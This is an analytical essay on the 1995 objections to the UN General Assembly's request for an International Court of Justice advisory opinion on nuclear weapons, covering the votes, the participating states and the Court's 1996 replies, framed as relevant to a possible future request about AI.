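# Objections to the 1994 request for a World Court opinion on nuclear weapons, and whether they would be raised over AI

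## The 1994 request and the Court's power to refuse it

On 15 December 1994 the United Nations General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice (the Court), the UN's principal judicial organ, whether international law ever permits the threat or use of nuclear weapons. In 1995 a number of governments, some with nuclear weapons and some without, told the Court that it should decline to answer. They called the question hypothetical and political, doubted that an answer would help the Assembly, and feared it would harm the disarmament talks then under way. In July 1996 the Court rejected these objections and gave its opinion. The Assembly could ask the Court about the development of artificial intelligence in the same way, and a government that disliked the question could take most of its arguments from the objections made in 1995.

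### Advisory opinions

The International Court of Justice decides contentious cases and gives advisory opinions. In a contentious case, one state sues another, both having accepted the Court's jurisdiction, and the judgment binds them. Advisory proceedings have no claimant or defendant. A UN body asks a legal question, and the Court gives that body an answer that binds nobody. Governments may submit written statements and speak at hearings. The Court wrote in *Legality of the Threat or Use of Nuclear Weapons* (1996) that the purpose of an advisory opinion is "to offer legal advice to the organs and institutions requesting the opinion".

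An advisory request was the practical way for opponents of nuclear weapons to bring the issue before the Court. It needed only a majority in a body with the right to request an opinion, whereas a lawsuit would have needed a defendant that had accepted the Court's jurisdiction.

### The two steps: jurisdiction, then discretion

Before answering any request, the Court first decides whether it has jurisdiction, the legal power to answer. If it does, it then decides whether there is a reason to use its discretion to refuse.

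The Court's jurisdiction depends on who is asking and what they ask. Article 96 of the UN Charter allows the General Assembly and the Security Council to request an opinion on "any legal question". Other UN organs and agencies may ask if the Assembly authorises them, but only about matters within the scope of their activities. Some of the states opposed to the 1994 request argued that this limit also applied to the Assembly. The Court left the point open, because the Assembly's request was within the scope of its activities anyway. Article 10 of the Charter covers any matter within the Charter's scope, Article 11 mentions disarmament and the regulation of armaments, and Article 13 gives the Assembly the task of encouraging the development of international law. The Assembly can only make recommendations on disarmament, but it could still request an opinion, because Article 96 does not require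 the requesting body to have the power to make a binding decision.

The question must also be a legal one. Under the test the Court took from its 1975 opinion on Western Sahara, a question is legal if it is framed in terms of law and raises problems of international law, so that it can be given an answer based on law. The Court found that the request met this test because the Assembly had asked whether certain conduct was compatible with existing rules, which the judges could identify, interpret and apply to nuclear weapons.

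The Court must refuse a request if it lacks jurisdiction. *Exposé écrit du Gouvernement de la République française* (1995), France's written statement to the Court, quotes a passage from a 1962 opinion that says the Court has no discretion when a question is not legal and must refuse to answer it. The Court refused an earlier request about nuclear weapons, from the World Health Organization (WHO), because it lacked jurisdiction.

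Article 65 of the Court's Statute, the treaty that governs its work, provides that the Court "may give" an advisory opinion. The Court has repeatedly held that "may" leaves it free to decline a question it has the power to answer, but it has also narrowed that freedom considerably. In its 1950 opinion on the peace treaties with Bulgaria, Hungary and Romania, it reasoned that its replies go to the UN organ that asked and not to states. Since the Court is itself a UN organ, replying is its share in the organisation's work, and a reply "in principle, should not be refused". In a 1956 case about complaints by staff of UNESCO, the UN's educational and cultural agency, it held that only "compelling reasons" could lead it to refuse. It repeated the phrase in opinions of 1962, 1971, 1973, 1975 and 1989, so the standard was well established by the time of the nuclear case.

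The governments that wanted a refusal did not challenge this standard. The *Statement of the Government of the United Kingdom* (1995) quotes the same 1950 opinion, choosing the passage in which the Court claimed "a large amount of discretion in the matter". It also cites the Western Sahara opinion for the principle that the Court must remain faithful to its judicial character even when it only advises. The French government accepted that refusal requires compelling reasons (*raisons décisives*) and argued that the case supplied several. The dispute was therefore over whether the reasons were strong enough, and the record was against the objectors, since the International Court of Justice noted in July 1996 that it had never used its discretion to refuse a request.

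The Court's predecessor, the Permanent Court of International Justice, once declined to answer a request, in the Eastern Carelia case of 1923. The question directly concerned an existing dispute between Finland and Soviet Russia. Russia was neither a member of the League of Nations nor a party to the Permanent Court's Statute, and it objected and refused to take part. The precedent was awkward for the states objecting in 1995, because the Permanent Court had declined to answer a question about an actual dispute with an absent party, while they complained that the General Assembly's question concerned no particular dispute.

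### How the question reached the Assembly

The idea for the request came from outside governments. To discredit the request, the UK government gave the Court a chronology of the campaign, though it took some of the details from the campaigners' own book. In August 1987 an American group, the Lawyers' Committee on Nuclear Policy, and the Association of Soviet Lawyers sponsored a conference in New York. The conference led to the International Association of Lawyers against Nuclear Arms, founded in Stockholm in April 1988. In September 1989 that association appealed to all UN members to obtain an Assembly resolution asking the Court about the "illegality" of using nuclear weapons. In January 1992 it joined with the International Peace Bureau and International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War to set up the World Court Project, which lobbied governments to sponsor a request in both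 the WHO and the Assembly.

The first request came from the WHO, whose assembly of member states asked the Court on 14 May 1993 whether a state that used nuclear weapons in war would breach its obligations under international law, including the WHO's constitution.

The request's sponsor in the General Assembly was the Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of states, mostly from Asia, Africa and Latin America, that had stayed out of both Cold War blocs. Indonesia introduced a draft on the Movement's behalf on 9 November 1993 in the First Committee, the disarmament committee on which all member states sit. Ten days later the sponsors dropped it. Indonesia explained that recent progress had made the elimination of nuclear weapons more likely, and that the Non-Aligned countries wished "to preserve the momentum". They were thinking particularly of the talks on the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban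 Treaty (CTBT), which would ban all nuclear test explosions. The objecting states often cited this explanation afterwards, since the sponsors themselves seemed to have conceded that a request could disturb negotiations.

The Movement's ministers met in Cairo from 31 May to 3 June 1994 and decided to bring the draft back and this time force a vote. Indonesia reintroduced it on 9 November 1994. Britain complained that nobody had said what had changed in the intervening year. Judging by the debates, the complaint seems fair, since Indonesia's main argument when the sponsors had to defend the draft in December was that the Movement's ministers had decided on it.

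In the Assembly, Malaysia made a better case for a second request. The WHO had asked only about the use of nuclear weapons in wartime. The new draft also covered threats to use them, applied to any circumstance, and came from the body that the Charter makes responsible for disarmament. France suspected that the sponsors were either guarding against the likely failure of the WHO's request, which it thought plainly inadmissible, or putting pressure on the judges. A second request did prove a sensible precaution, since the WHO's request failed and only the Assembly's produced an opinion.

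### The wording

In resolution 49/75 K, the Assembly asked the Court to reply "urgently" to this question: "Is the threat or use of nuclear weapons in any circumstance permitted under ..." The preamble lists seven resolutions, from 1961 to 1991, in which the Assembly had already declared that using nuclear weapons would violate the Charter and be a crime against humanity. It also recalls the Secretary-General's advice, in his report *An Agenda for Peace*, that UN organs should turn to the Court more often.

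The French version of the question asks whether the threat or use of nuclear weapons is permitted *en toute circonstance*, which can be read as "in every circumstance". Read that way, the answer is plainly no, since, as France pointed out, no weapon is lawful in every circumstance. The International Court of Justice declined to rule on the difference between the French and English texts because the aim was clearly to find out whether such threat or use is legal or illegal.

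Some states made a more serious complaint about the word "permitted", which they said wrongly implied that a state needs a rule authorising it to use a weapon. In their view, states are free to do whatever no rule forbids, so the Assembly should have asked whether nuclear weapons were prohibited. They cited the *Lotus* case, in which the Permanent Court had held that restrictions on the independence of states cannot be presumed. The Court avoided this argument too. The nuclear-armed states that appeared before it accepted, or at least did not dispute, that international law, especially humanitarian law, limited what they could do, so the choice of word made little difference to the case.

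### The votes

Opponents in New York first tried to prevent any vote on the draft with a no-action motion, a proposal to adjourn debate on a text. Members must vote on such a motion immediately after two speeches on each side. The record of the UN General Assembly First Committee's *24th Meeting* (1994) shows that Morocco moved one on 18 November, with Germany and Hungary speaking for it and Indonesia and Colombia against. That motion failed, as did another that France moved when the full Assembly took up the draft on 15 December. France then proposed deleting the word "urgently", and the sponsors blocked the amendment with a no-action motion of their own.

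| Date (1994) | Body | Proposal | For | Against | Abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 November | First Committee | Morocco: no action on the draft | 45 | 67 | 15 |
| 18 November | First Committee | Adopt the draft | 77 | 33 | 21 |
| 15 December | Full Assembly | France: no action on the draft | 58 | 68 | 26 |
| 15 December | Full Assembly | Indonesia: no action on deleting "urgently" | 61 | 56 | 30 |
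| 15 December | Full Assembly | Adopt the draft as resolution 49/75 K | 78 | 43 | 38 |

The British and French statements to the Court differ on one of these numbers, the abstentions on the French motion of 15 December. Britain gives 16 and France gives 26. The official record of the UN General Assembly's *90th meeting* (1994) confirms France's figure, with a total of 26 abstentions and 26 states named in the roll call.

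That motion was the closest the request came to failing in New York. If six of the states that voted against the motion had voted for it, the Assembly would have taken no decision on the draft that day. The margin in the final vote was wider, at 78 to 43, but support had hardly grown in the four weeks since the committee vote, while opposition had grown by ten states. All 33 states that had voted no in committee did so again, joined by Argentina, which had abstained, and nine states that had not voted on the draft in committee. Five earlier supporters (Chile, Guinea, Maldives, Swaziland, and Trinidad and Tobago) abstained. The French government emphasised this trend, and the fact that the 78 states in favour were only about 40 per cent of the UN's 185 members.

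Governments without nuclear weapons were split on the request. New Zealand voted in favour. Benin and Senegal voted against, although both belonged to the Non-Aligned Movement, on whose behalf Indonesia had submitted the draft. Sweden's government held that any use of nuclear weapons would break international law, but it abstained because it worried that a second request would delay the Court's work on the first. Maldives gave a similar reason for changing its vote.

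### Who took part and who objected

The Court invited written statements by 20 June 1995 and received them from 28 states:

- from Europe and North America: Bosnia and Herzegovina, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, the Netherlands, Russia, San Marino, Sweden, the United Kingdom and the United States;
- from Asia and the Middle East: India, Iran, Japan, Malaysia, North Korea and Qatar;
- from the Pacific: the Marshall Islands, Nauru, New Zealand, Samoa and the Solomon Islands;
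- from Africa and Latin America: Burundi, Ecuador, Egypt, Lesotho and Mexico.

Egypt, Nauru and the Solomon Islands also sent comments on what the others had written, though Nauru later withdrew its own.

The hearings ran from 30 October to 15 November 1995 and also covered the WHO's request. Twenty-two states spoke. Five of them had filed nothing in writing on the Assembly's question: Australia, Costa Rica, Indonesia, the Philippines and Zimbabwe. They brought the number of states that argued the case, in writing or orally, to 33. Japan's delegation included the mayors of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and the Marshall Islands brought a council member from Rongelap Atoll.

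The opinion itself is the best guide to which of these states asked the Court to decline. The judges used one passage from the United States' written statement to summarize most of the reasons for refusing, then cited the United Kingdom, France, Finland, the Netherlands and Germany to the same effect. These six are probably a minimum, because elsewhere the opinion attributes arguments only to "some States" or "certain States".

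Three of the six had no nuclear weapons. Germany and the Netherlands had a clear interest, since they were NATO members protected by American nuclear weapons. Finland belonged to no military alliance, which makes it harder to dismiss the objections as the self-interest of nuclear-armed states and their dependants. But all six had voted against the resolution in December, according to the roll call for the UN General Assembly's *Request for an advisory opinion from the International Court of Justice* (1994).

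Russia is a less certain case. In the First Committee its delegate announced a vote against the draft and called the use of nuclear weapons "above all a political, not a legal problem", because these weapons now served to deter war and no longer to fight it. The *Written Statement of the Government of the Russian Federation* questioned whether the WHO's earlier request was well founded. But Russia filed a separate statement on the Assembly's question, and the Court did not cite that statement among those asking for a refusal. At the hearings Russia argued about the law. On 10 November 1995 the head of its foreign ministry's legal department told the Court that international law contained no general ban on the threat or use of nuclear weapons as such (Khodakov, 2006, *Russian Federation*). It is safest to say that Russia opposed the request in New York and defended the legality of its weapons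 in The Hague. Without better evidence, it does not belong on the list of objecting states.

China did not vote on the request, though it voted on other disarmament drafts before and after it at the same sitting of the Assembly. It also made no written or oral statement to the Court. Of the other four nuclear-weapon states recognised by the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), three asked the Court to decline the request and one argued mainly that no general prohibition existed.

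On 8 July 1996 the Court voted thirteen to one to answer the Assembly's request. Oda cast the one vote against, because he thought the Court should have used its discretion to refuse (*Dissenting Opinion of Judge Oda*). The judges agreed far less about the law itself, and *Dissenting Opinion of Judge Shahabuddeen* notes that the reply passed by a bare majority.

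## The objection that the question was abstract and hypothetical

The judges chose an American passage to summarize the case for refusal, and it begins by calling the Assembly's question "vague and abstract". That phrase covered three complaints, and the objecting states moved between them so freely that it can be hard to tell which one a government was making. The first was that the request did not arise from an actual dispute between particular states over a particular use or threat. The second was that the question was too general. The third, and most serious, was that the answer depended on facts about events that had not happened.

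A question can have one of these faults without the others. An abstract question is about what the rules are, apart from any particular dispute or event. Whether soldiers may ever torture a prisoner of war is an abstract question, and a lawyer can answer it at once because the ban has no exceptions. A hypothetical question depends on imagined facts. The same lawyer could not say whether bombing a port in some future war would be lawful without knowing what was in the port, how many people lived beside it and what the attacker hoped to gain. The Court had long accepted abstract questions, so the objecting states had to show that the Assembly's question was hypothetical, like the one about the port.

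The Government of the United States (1995) objected in its written statement that the request presented no "dispute or situation" on which specific legal advice would be useful. The French government put more weight on the question's generality. Article 65 of the Statute requires requests to be in exact terms, and France argued that this one was not, because it identified no treaty, rule or even branch of international law and left out the facts that might matter.

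### The British argument from missing facts

Britain gave the fullest account of the missing facts. It acknowledged that the Court had said several times that it could answer abstract questions, but argued that judges must still be able to analyse such a question in "some particular factual matrix", meaning circumstances definite enough for them to apply the law to.

The argument then went as follows. No treaty directly and specifically bans the threat or use of nuclear weapons in general. Whether a state may use one therefore depends on rules that apply to every weapon, chiefly the law of self-defence and the laws of armed conflict. Those rules give different results in different circumstances, and the Assembly had not described any. The Court would have to consider:

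- the location, scale and nature of the attack that provoked the nuclear response, and whether it had begun or was only imminent;
- the means of defence available to the state under attack;
- what the attacker appeared to want;
- the type of nuclear weapon that the defender used;
- the weapon's effects in that particular place, including harm to non-military targets and long-term damage to the environment.

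Britain called the possible combinations "virtually unlimited". In effect, it had listed the facts a judge would need under each of the two bodies of law it thought relevant. A judge needs the items about the attack and the available defences to decide whether a state could act in self-defence and how far it could go. The items about the weapon and its effects matter mostly under the laws of armed conflict.

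Britain also relied on Manley Hudson, an American jurist who later sat on the Permanent Court. Hudson wrote in 1925 that the Permanent Court had been asked not "to propound the law, but to apply it". This is weaker support than Britain made it seem, because Hudson was describing the requests the Permanent Court had received in its first few years. In the passage Britain quoted, he did not say that it would have to refuse a different kind of request.

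The United States and France argued that guessing at the facts would be improper as well as difficult. The United States wrote that lawfulness would depend on factors "that can only be guessed at", such as the military need to destroy the target and the size of the risk to civilians, and that judges should not speculate about something so important. France said that the Court handles evidence with particular caution even for past events, whose facts are fairly easy to establish. Here the Court would have to supply the facts itself, and France denied that a court could base a legal assessment on circumstances of its own making.

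This is a serious objection. In a lawsuit each side can challenge the other's evidence, but nobody can disprove an invented fact, and whoever invents it has a large influence on the result. In the International Court of Justice's *Verbatim Record* (1995) of the hearing on 15 November, John McNeill, a lawyer for the US Department of Defense, criticised a WHO report on the effects of nuclear war that was among the evidence. Its four scenarios involved attacks on large urban areas or on a substantial number of military targets, and none involved a few accurate strikes with low-yield weapons against a few military targets away from cities. A judge who had only the WHO's scenarios would probably condemn every use of nuclear weapons, while one who had only McNeill's might see little wrong with them.

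At the same hearing Conrad Harper, the US State Department's Legal Adviser, distinguished abstract from hypothetical questions more clearly than the written statements had. He accepted that the Court had been willing to answer abstract questions, but said this request was different because the judges would need to make a series of "hypothetical, speculative factual assumptions" before they could reach a legal conclusion. Sir Nicholas Lyell, the British Attorney-General, argued that an answer that ignored the facts would be legally unsound, and that an answer that everything depended on the facts would be of no practical use.

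The precedents for this argument were weak. Harper and the French government both quoted a sentence from the Court's 1971 opinion on Namibia that says a court must know the relevant facts before it can pronounce on legal questions. But the Court wrote that sentence to explain why it could give an opinion, after South Africa had doubted whether it should give one that required extensive findings of fact. Harper also cited the Eastern Carelia case, in which the Permanent Court doubted that it could obtain enough material to settle a question of fact because Russia refused to take part. Neither case involved facts that did not yet exist, so the objecting states were asking the Court to go further than it or its predecessor had gone.

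### Egypt's reply and the 1948 opinion

*Written Comments of Egypt on Other Written Statements*, submitted before the hearings opened, traced the written objections to a single confusion between the Court's contentious and advisory work. It argued that judges need the factual background to settle a dispute but not to advise a UN organ, so Britain's demand for a "factual matrix" was appropriate only in contentious cases.

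Egypt cited seven written statements as raising the objection, those of the six objecting states already identified and Russia's. This is only weak evidence that Russia raised it, because Egypt's sentence combined several arguments, including the claim that the answer depends on the circumstances. A government can make that claim while arguing about the law itself.

Egypt relied on the Court's 1948 opinion on the admission of new members to the UN. Members were deadlocked over admissions, and the Assembly had asked whether a state voting on an application could insist on conditions that Article 4 of the Charter does not mention. The Court rejected the argument that it should not deal with a question in abstract terms as "a mere affirmation devoid of any justification", and said it could advise on "any legal question, abstract or otherwise". Egypt also cited opinions from 1954 and 1971 in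 which the Court took the same position.

Egypt also cited Judge Azevedo's individual opinion in the 1948 case. He thought the Court could quite properly give an abstract answer that might later apply to several different situations. Much legal advice is like this. But the passage, as Egypt quoted it, ends with a Latin maxim, *minima circumstantia facti magnam diversitatem juris*, which means roughly that the smallest change in the facts makes a great difference to the law. The maxim supports the point Britain made with its list of variables.

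Lyell argued to the International Court of Justice that the 1948 case was different. He said the question then was abstract only in that it did not name the states applying for UN membership, while the facts were "crystal clear" and members were already arguing about them. The French government added that the Court had been interpreting a particular text. Both points are sound, because a judge can work out what Article 4 of the Charter allows without knowing who has applied, but cannot work out whether a nuclear strike would be proportionate without knowing what it would hit. The 1948 ruling settled that the Court may answer abstract questions, which Britain, France and the United States all accepted by 1995, but not what it should do when the answer depends on events that have not occurred.

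Egypt's reply therefore works well against the complaint that there was no dispute, and fairly well against the complaint that the question was too general. To answer the objection that facts were missing, Egypt also had to show that judges could say something worthwhile about nuclear weapons without the facts on Britain's list. It tried to show this elsewhere in its case by arguing that the law already prohibited every threat or use of nuclear weapons.

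### Paragraph 15 of the opinion

The International Court of Justice dealt with the whole objection in paragraph 15 of its opinion. It first wrote that by "vague and abstract" some states "appeared to mean" that there was no specific dispute. It answered, as Egypt had, that advisory opinions do not exist to settle disputes, at least directly, so the lack of one was no reason to refuse the request. This answer is convincing, and none of the objecting states had a good reply to it.

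The Court then addressed the generality of the question, quoting its own words from 1948, including "abstract or otherwise". It did not discuss Lyell's attempt to distinguish the 1948 case, and this paragraph of its opinion does not mention France's complaint that the request was not in exact terms. But the Court later found that the question's aim was clear, which probably answers that complaint, since a question can be very broad without being unclear.

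The Court then addressed the fear that it might have to make "hypothetical or speculative declarations". It replied that it would not "necessarily have to write 'scenarios'", study different types of nuclear weapon, or evaluate complex and controversial technological, strategic and scientific information. It would simply apply the relevant legal rules to the issues.

This is an assurance about how the judges expected to proceed, and the word "necessarily" weakens it. They did not say which rules they could apply without the facts on Britain's list, or how. They also changed the complaint slightly. Britain and the United States had said that the law could not give a result without certain facts. The Court treated this as a worry that the abstract wording might tempt it to speculate, which it could answer by promising not to.

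A better reply to part of the objection appears two paragraphs earlier, where the International Court of Justice explained why the question was a legal one. It described its task as assessing "the legality of the possible conduct of States". People usually want legal advice before they act. A foreign ministry planning a blockade, for example, would want its lawyers' advice before the ships sailed. The fact that nobody had yet used the weapons in the way the judges would be considering is therefore not enough to sustain the objection.

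The Court could also have pointed out that Britain's variables matter only if no rule bans nuclear weapons outright. States that have joined the 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention may not use chemical weapons, and a judge can tell them so without asking about the target or the scale of the attack they face. To accept the objection, the Court would first have had to decide that there was no such rule for nuclear weapons, which was one of the main issues in the case. It could investigate that by reading treaties and examining what states had done and said, without imagining a war. The British, French and American governments had all done this in the later parts of their written statements, and had told the Court that no general ban existed. They were entitled to argue in the alternative, but in doing so they showed that lawyers could answer a large part of the Assembly's question without the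 missing facts.

### Two weapons

If there is no outright ban, only the general rules are left. Neither Britain nor the United States disputed that those rules apply to nuclear weapons. A court can state each rule without knowing anything about a particular war, but the number of facts it needs to apply them varies a great deal. For example, a state might fire a low-yield nuclear weapon at an enemy warship on the high seas, or it might drop a large one on a city.

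| Rule | What it requires | What a judge must know to apply it |
|---|---|---|
| Distinction | Attackers may aim only at military targets, never at civilians | What the attacker was aiming at |
| Unnecessary suffering | Weapons must not cause more injury than a legitimate military goal requires | The goal, and whether another weapon would have achieved it |
| Proportionality in attack | Expected civilian losses must not be excessive compared with the expected military advantage | The likely losses and the value of the target |
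| Necessity and proportionality in self-defence | A state must need to use force to defend itself, and the force must be in proportion to the threat | The attack or threat, and the other means of defence |

Judges need the fewest facts to apply the duty to distinguish civilians from combatants. The strike at sea complies with this duty because a warship is a military target. The strike on the city violates it if the state is aiming at the residents, whatever the weapon's yield, and judges can say so without specifying a scenario. Even this rule has a possible exception, because McNeill argued that a state might justify an otherwise unlawful strike as a reprisal for the enemy's own violations.

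The ban on unnecessary suffering is also easy to state but harder to apply. McNeill described it as a ban on weapons designed to make people suffer more than a military objective requires, and a court could often judge that from the design alone. But he added that the lawfulness of a particular use depends on whether the objective required that weapon. On that view, the burns and radiation sickness of the warship's crew would count as unnecessary if a torpedo could have sunk the ship, but might not if only a nuclear weapon could have stopped it.

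A judge can hardly begin to assess proportionality without facts. Suppose the target was a naval headquarters in the middle of the city. Most people would say that no headquarters could justify so many deaths, and a court might well agree on very little evidence. Lyell would not concede even that in principle. He told the International Court of Justice that the greater the military advantage, the greater the civilian losses the law may tolerate, and that where a nation's survival was at stake it was "dangerously wrong" to say that a nuclear weapon could never pass the test. Even someone who finds this alarming can accept that a judge has to know both the military advantage and the civilian losses. The warship may be an easier case, since there might be no civilians nearby, but that depends on where it was, how high the weapon exploded and which way the wind was blowing. Damage to the sea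 counts as well, because the Court held that states must take the environment into account when they assess what is necessary and proportionate.

To apply the limits on self-defence, the judges would also need to know how the fighting started, which they could not learn from facts about the weapon or the target. If the state that fired at the warship was the aggressor, its strike was unlawful even if it harmed no civilians. If it was facing invasion and had no other way to stop the fleet, its case would be much stronger.

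The request asked whether the threat or use of nuclear weapons was permitted "in any circumstance". To answer "never", the Court would have to be sure that every possible use was unlawful, including a small strike on a warship far from land. Without an outright ban, the objection was strongest here, because the missing facts mattered more for judging that strike than for judging an attack on a city. But the objection also worked against the nuclear-armed states, since a judge without enough facts to condemn the strike on the warship could not approve it either.

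The objection was also a poor argument for giving no answer at all. The judges could say whether an outright ban existed, state the general rules, condemn attacks aimed at civilians, and say that the rest depended on the circumstances. Lyell's dilemma left out this middle course. Such an answer is legally sound and more informative than saying only that everything depends on the facts.

The International Court of Justice accepted Britain's point for one rule, the prohibition of genocide. Some states had argued that using nuclear weapons would violate the Genocide Convention. The Court replied that a violation would require an intent to destroy a group as such, and that it could find such an intent only after considering "the circumstances specific to each case".

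The Court also left itself wider room to give an incomplete answer. In paragraph 19, after rejecting all the reasons for refusing, it added that whether it could give a complete answer was "an entirely different question" from whether it should answer at all. This was its best reply to the argument from missing facts, though the Court did not present it as one. It had suggested in paragraph 15 that it could manage without the facts, but it now allowed that it might not be able to, and later in the opinion it said that it lacked the facts to decide part of the question.

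## The objection that an opinion would be of no use to the General Assembly

The objecting states also argued that the Assembly would have no use for even a complete answer, because a body with nothing to decide does not need legal advice. The United States said in one sentence that an opinion would give the Assembly "no practical assistance". Britain and France argued the point at length.

The UK government began by citing the Court's own warnings against rulings that would be "devoid of object or purpose" or "remote from reality". The second phrase comes from the Northern Cameroons case of 1963. Cameroon had sued Britain over how it had governed a trust territory, which had since become part of Nigeria. The Court declined to decide the case because even a complete victory for Cameroon could have had no practical effect. It said in the same judgment that such limits also apply to its advisory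 work.

Britain argued from the Northern Cameroons judgment that the Court should answer only if an opinion was likely to be constructive. The judgment does not support so broad a rule. In 1963 the subject of the lawsuit had disappeared, whereas in 1995 nuclear weapons still existed and the Assembly debated them every year.

### The four British categories

Britain then sorted the Court's earlier advisory opinions into four categories. It argued that in all four, the benefit of settling a legal question had clearly outweighed any trouble the answer might cause, and that the nuclear request fit none of them.

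| Category | Britain's examples | Why the nuclear request did not fit, according to Britain |
|---|---|---|
| A dispute inside an organisation about its own constitution | Admission of new UN members (1948 and 1950); composition of an international maritime safety committee (1960) | The Charter's articles on force and self-defence set rules for states and do not deal with the UN's powers or internal workings |
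| Guidance on how a UN body should carry out its functions | Whether the UN could claim compensation for an injured agent (1949); how the Secretary-General should handle reservations to the Genocide Convention (1951); Western Sahara (1975) | The question was about the rights and duties of states, other bodies were dealing with nuclear disarmament, and no new problem was holding up the Assembly's work |
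| An agreement between an organisation and a member state | The WHO's regional office in Egypt (1980); the UN's headquarters agreement with the United States (1988) | The UN had no agreement with any member on the use of nuclear weapons |
| Duties of states that follow from UN decisions | Namibia (1971), after the UN had ended South Africa's mandate over the territory | The Assembly had no power to impose duties on states concerning nuclear weapons |

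The list fairly describes the kinds of question the Court had answered, but it does not show that the Court could answer no others. Britain's only example of an opinion on duties that follow from UN decisions was the 1971 opinion on Namibia. If the judges had kept to the kinds of question the Court had answered before then, they might have had to refuse that request.

Britain's leading example also shows how hard it is to tell whether an opinion has been useful. Britain told the Court that the opinions on admission had been "most constructive", and that the deadlock over new members had ended and the UN had moved rapidly towards universal membership. But the deadlock lasted until December 1955, when the Assembly admitted sixteen states at once under a political bargain. The Court had advised in 1948 that a member could not make its vote for one applicant depend on the admission of others,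 so the bargain hardly followed its advice. Britain had four decades of hindsight, and it would be much harder for judges to predict the effect of an opinion they had not yet written.

### Egypt's reply

Egypt dismissed the list as "a mere academic representation", one of many possible lists, which could not bind the Court. The Court was bound by its Statute, which allows an opinion on "any legal question". Egypt thought that Britain had again confused advisory proceedings with lawsuits. A state that sues another must show a legal interest in the outcome, but a UN body that asks for advice need not. Egypt argued that, under the Charter, the body itself judges whether an opinion would help its present and future work. It also quoted the Court's 1950 statement that no state can prevent an opinion which the UN considers desirable.

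Egypt added that the request would in any case count as a request for guidance on the Assembly's functions. Peace and disarmament are central to the UN's purposes, and the Assembly may discuss anything within the scope of the Charter. An opinion would set out the law that applied to the subject the Assembly was discussing and help negotiators by leaving them less to argue about.

Egypt cited a resolution from the General Assembly's first session, in January 1946, as evidence of the Assembly's long concern with the legality of nuclear weapons. That resolution set up a commission on atomic energy and asked it for proposals to eliminate atomic weapons, but did not address whether using them was lawful. Better evidence is the declaration of 1961, in which the Assembly declared the use of nuclear weapons contrary to the Charter. It also asked the Secretary-General to consult governments about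 a treaty banning their use.

The proposed treaty suggests a more definite purpose for an opinion than any Egypt gave in this part of its comments. An assembly that is considering a treaty against using a weapon has good reason to ask whether the law already forbids it. If it does, a treaty would confirm the ban and settle arguments about its details; if not, states that want a ban have to persuade the others to accept one. The answer would therefore guide the Assembly's own work, even though the question concerns the duties of states. Britain conceded that the South-West Africa and Western Sahara opinions also bore on those duties, but still classed them as guidance because their main purpose was to help the Assembly.

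### The missing explanation and the Western Sahara opinion

The sponsors never explained why the General Assembly needed an opinion for its own work. The French government told the Court that neither the resolution nor the debates that preceded it gave any such reason, though it mentioned two delegations that had come close. Papua New Guinea had said that an opinion would help to strengthen the NPT and advance total disarmament, and Iran had said that governments should be able to examine every means of creating a world free of nuclear weapons. France took Iran's remark as proof that the sponsors wanted support for a political goal. Papua New Guinea's remark does describe a benefit, but a very general one, and Indonesia had given little reason for the request beyond the ministers' decision.

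France and Britain contrasted this with the opinion on Western Sahara, a Spanish colony that Morocco and Mauritania both claimed. The International Court of Justice (1975) found that the Assembly wanted advice for "a practical and contemporary purpose". The Assembly was to decide on a policy for decolonising the territory at its next session, and it wanted to know the law first.

Spain had objected to that request in much the same terms as Britain and France used twenty years later, calling the questions academic and without practical effect. According to the Court's summary of the 1975 opinion, Spain argued that the UN had already settled on a referendum, which Spain would hold under UN supervision. The Court rejected the objection because the Assembly still had some choice about how the people of the territory would exercise their right to self-determination, and legal advice could help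 it choose.

The 1975 opinion therefore gave the objecting states a test to cite. Before answering, the Court had satisfied itself that the questions were relevant and had a practical effect at the time. But in the passage from which France took the words about practical effect, the Court said it was not for the judges to decide how much influence their opinion would have on the Assembly.

The nuclear request looks weak beside the one on Western Sahara. The Assembly asked the Court to reply "urgently" but did not name any decision that depended on the reply. In the preamble to the resolution, it complained of slow progress towards eliminating nuclear weapons but did not link the question to any next step. France's description of the debates was largely accurate. This does not show that the request had no purpose, because the Statute requires an exact question and the relevant documents but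 no statement of reasons. The Assembly could have used the answer when considering the proposed treaty, for example.

France also argued more generally that, under the Charter, decisions to disarm belong to sovereign states. The Assembly may only recommend principles under Article 11, and Article 26 gives the Security Council the task of drawing up plans for regulating armaments. An opinion, it said, would neither bind states nor be addressed to them, so it could have no legal effect on what they did. The Assembly also did not need an opinion to make recommendations about nuclear weapons, because it had been making them for decades without one.

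This objection is too broad. No advisory opinion binds states, and a UN body can nearly always carry on without legal advice, so by this reasoning hardly any request would be useful. The Assembly's past recommendations also give France little support. The Assembly had declared seven times that using nuclear weapons was unlawful, without asking a court whether that was true, and the nuclear-armed states denied it. It could therefore benefit from having a court check the claim, even though France could reasonably conclude that the majority had already made up its mind.

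### The work of other bodies

Britain argued that the Court, as an organ of the UN, should consider whether an opinion would help the whole organisation and not just the body that had asked. It then said the important work on nuclear weapons was happening elsewhere. The Charter gives the Security Council primary responsibility for peace and security. The Conference on Disarmament, the negotiating body in Geneva, was working on specific measures such as limits on testing, and was not debating whether using a weapon would be lawful. In May 1995 the NPT's members had extended the treaty indefinitely, after negotiations in which, Britain said, the legality of using nuclear weapons "was not a factor".

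France found similar evidence in the Security Council. In April 1995 the Council had welcomed new promises by the nuclear-weapon states about when they would not use these weapons and how they would help a state attacked with them. According to France, nobody in the Council's debate mentioned the request then before the Court, and only Malaysia touched on legality.

All this shows that diplomats could negotiate without an opinion. It is much weaker evidence that the Assembly had no use for one, since the Assembly has its own role under the Charter and had asked the question for itself. The argument would also have left almost no one able to ask. The Conference on Disarmament had no right to request an opinion. The Security Council did, but a request from it was unlikely because its five permanent members, each with a veto, were the five nuclear-weapon states recognised by the NPT.

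### Paragraphs 11, 12 and 16 of the opinion

Britain had offered the point about other bodies as a reason for the International Court of Justice to use its discretion, but the Court replied to it while deciding whether it had jurisdiction. In paragraph 11 the Court set out the Assembly's powers under the Charter, and in paragraph 12 it described how the Assembly had used them. The First Committee debated nuclear weapons every year, and the Assembly had held special sessions on disarmament in 1978, 1982 and 1988 and commissioned studies of the weapons' effects. The UN's Disarmament Commission had met annually since 1978. Given this record, the Court said, it did not matter that other bodies were doing important work on nuclear disarmament or that the Assembly could only make recommendations.

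This answers Britain's suggestion that nuclear weapons were mainly the business of other bodies, but not the French complaint, because the Assembly's long interest in nuclear weapons does not show what it meant to do with a legal opinion about them.

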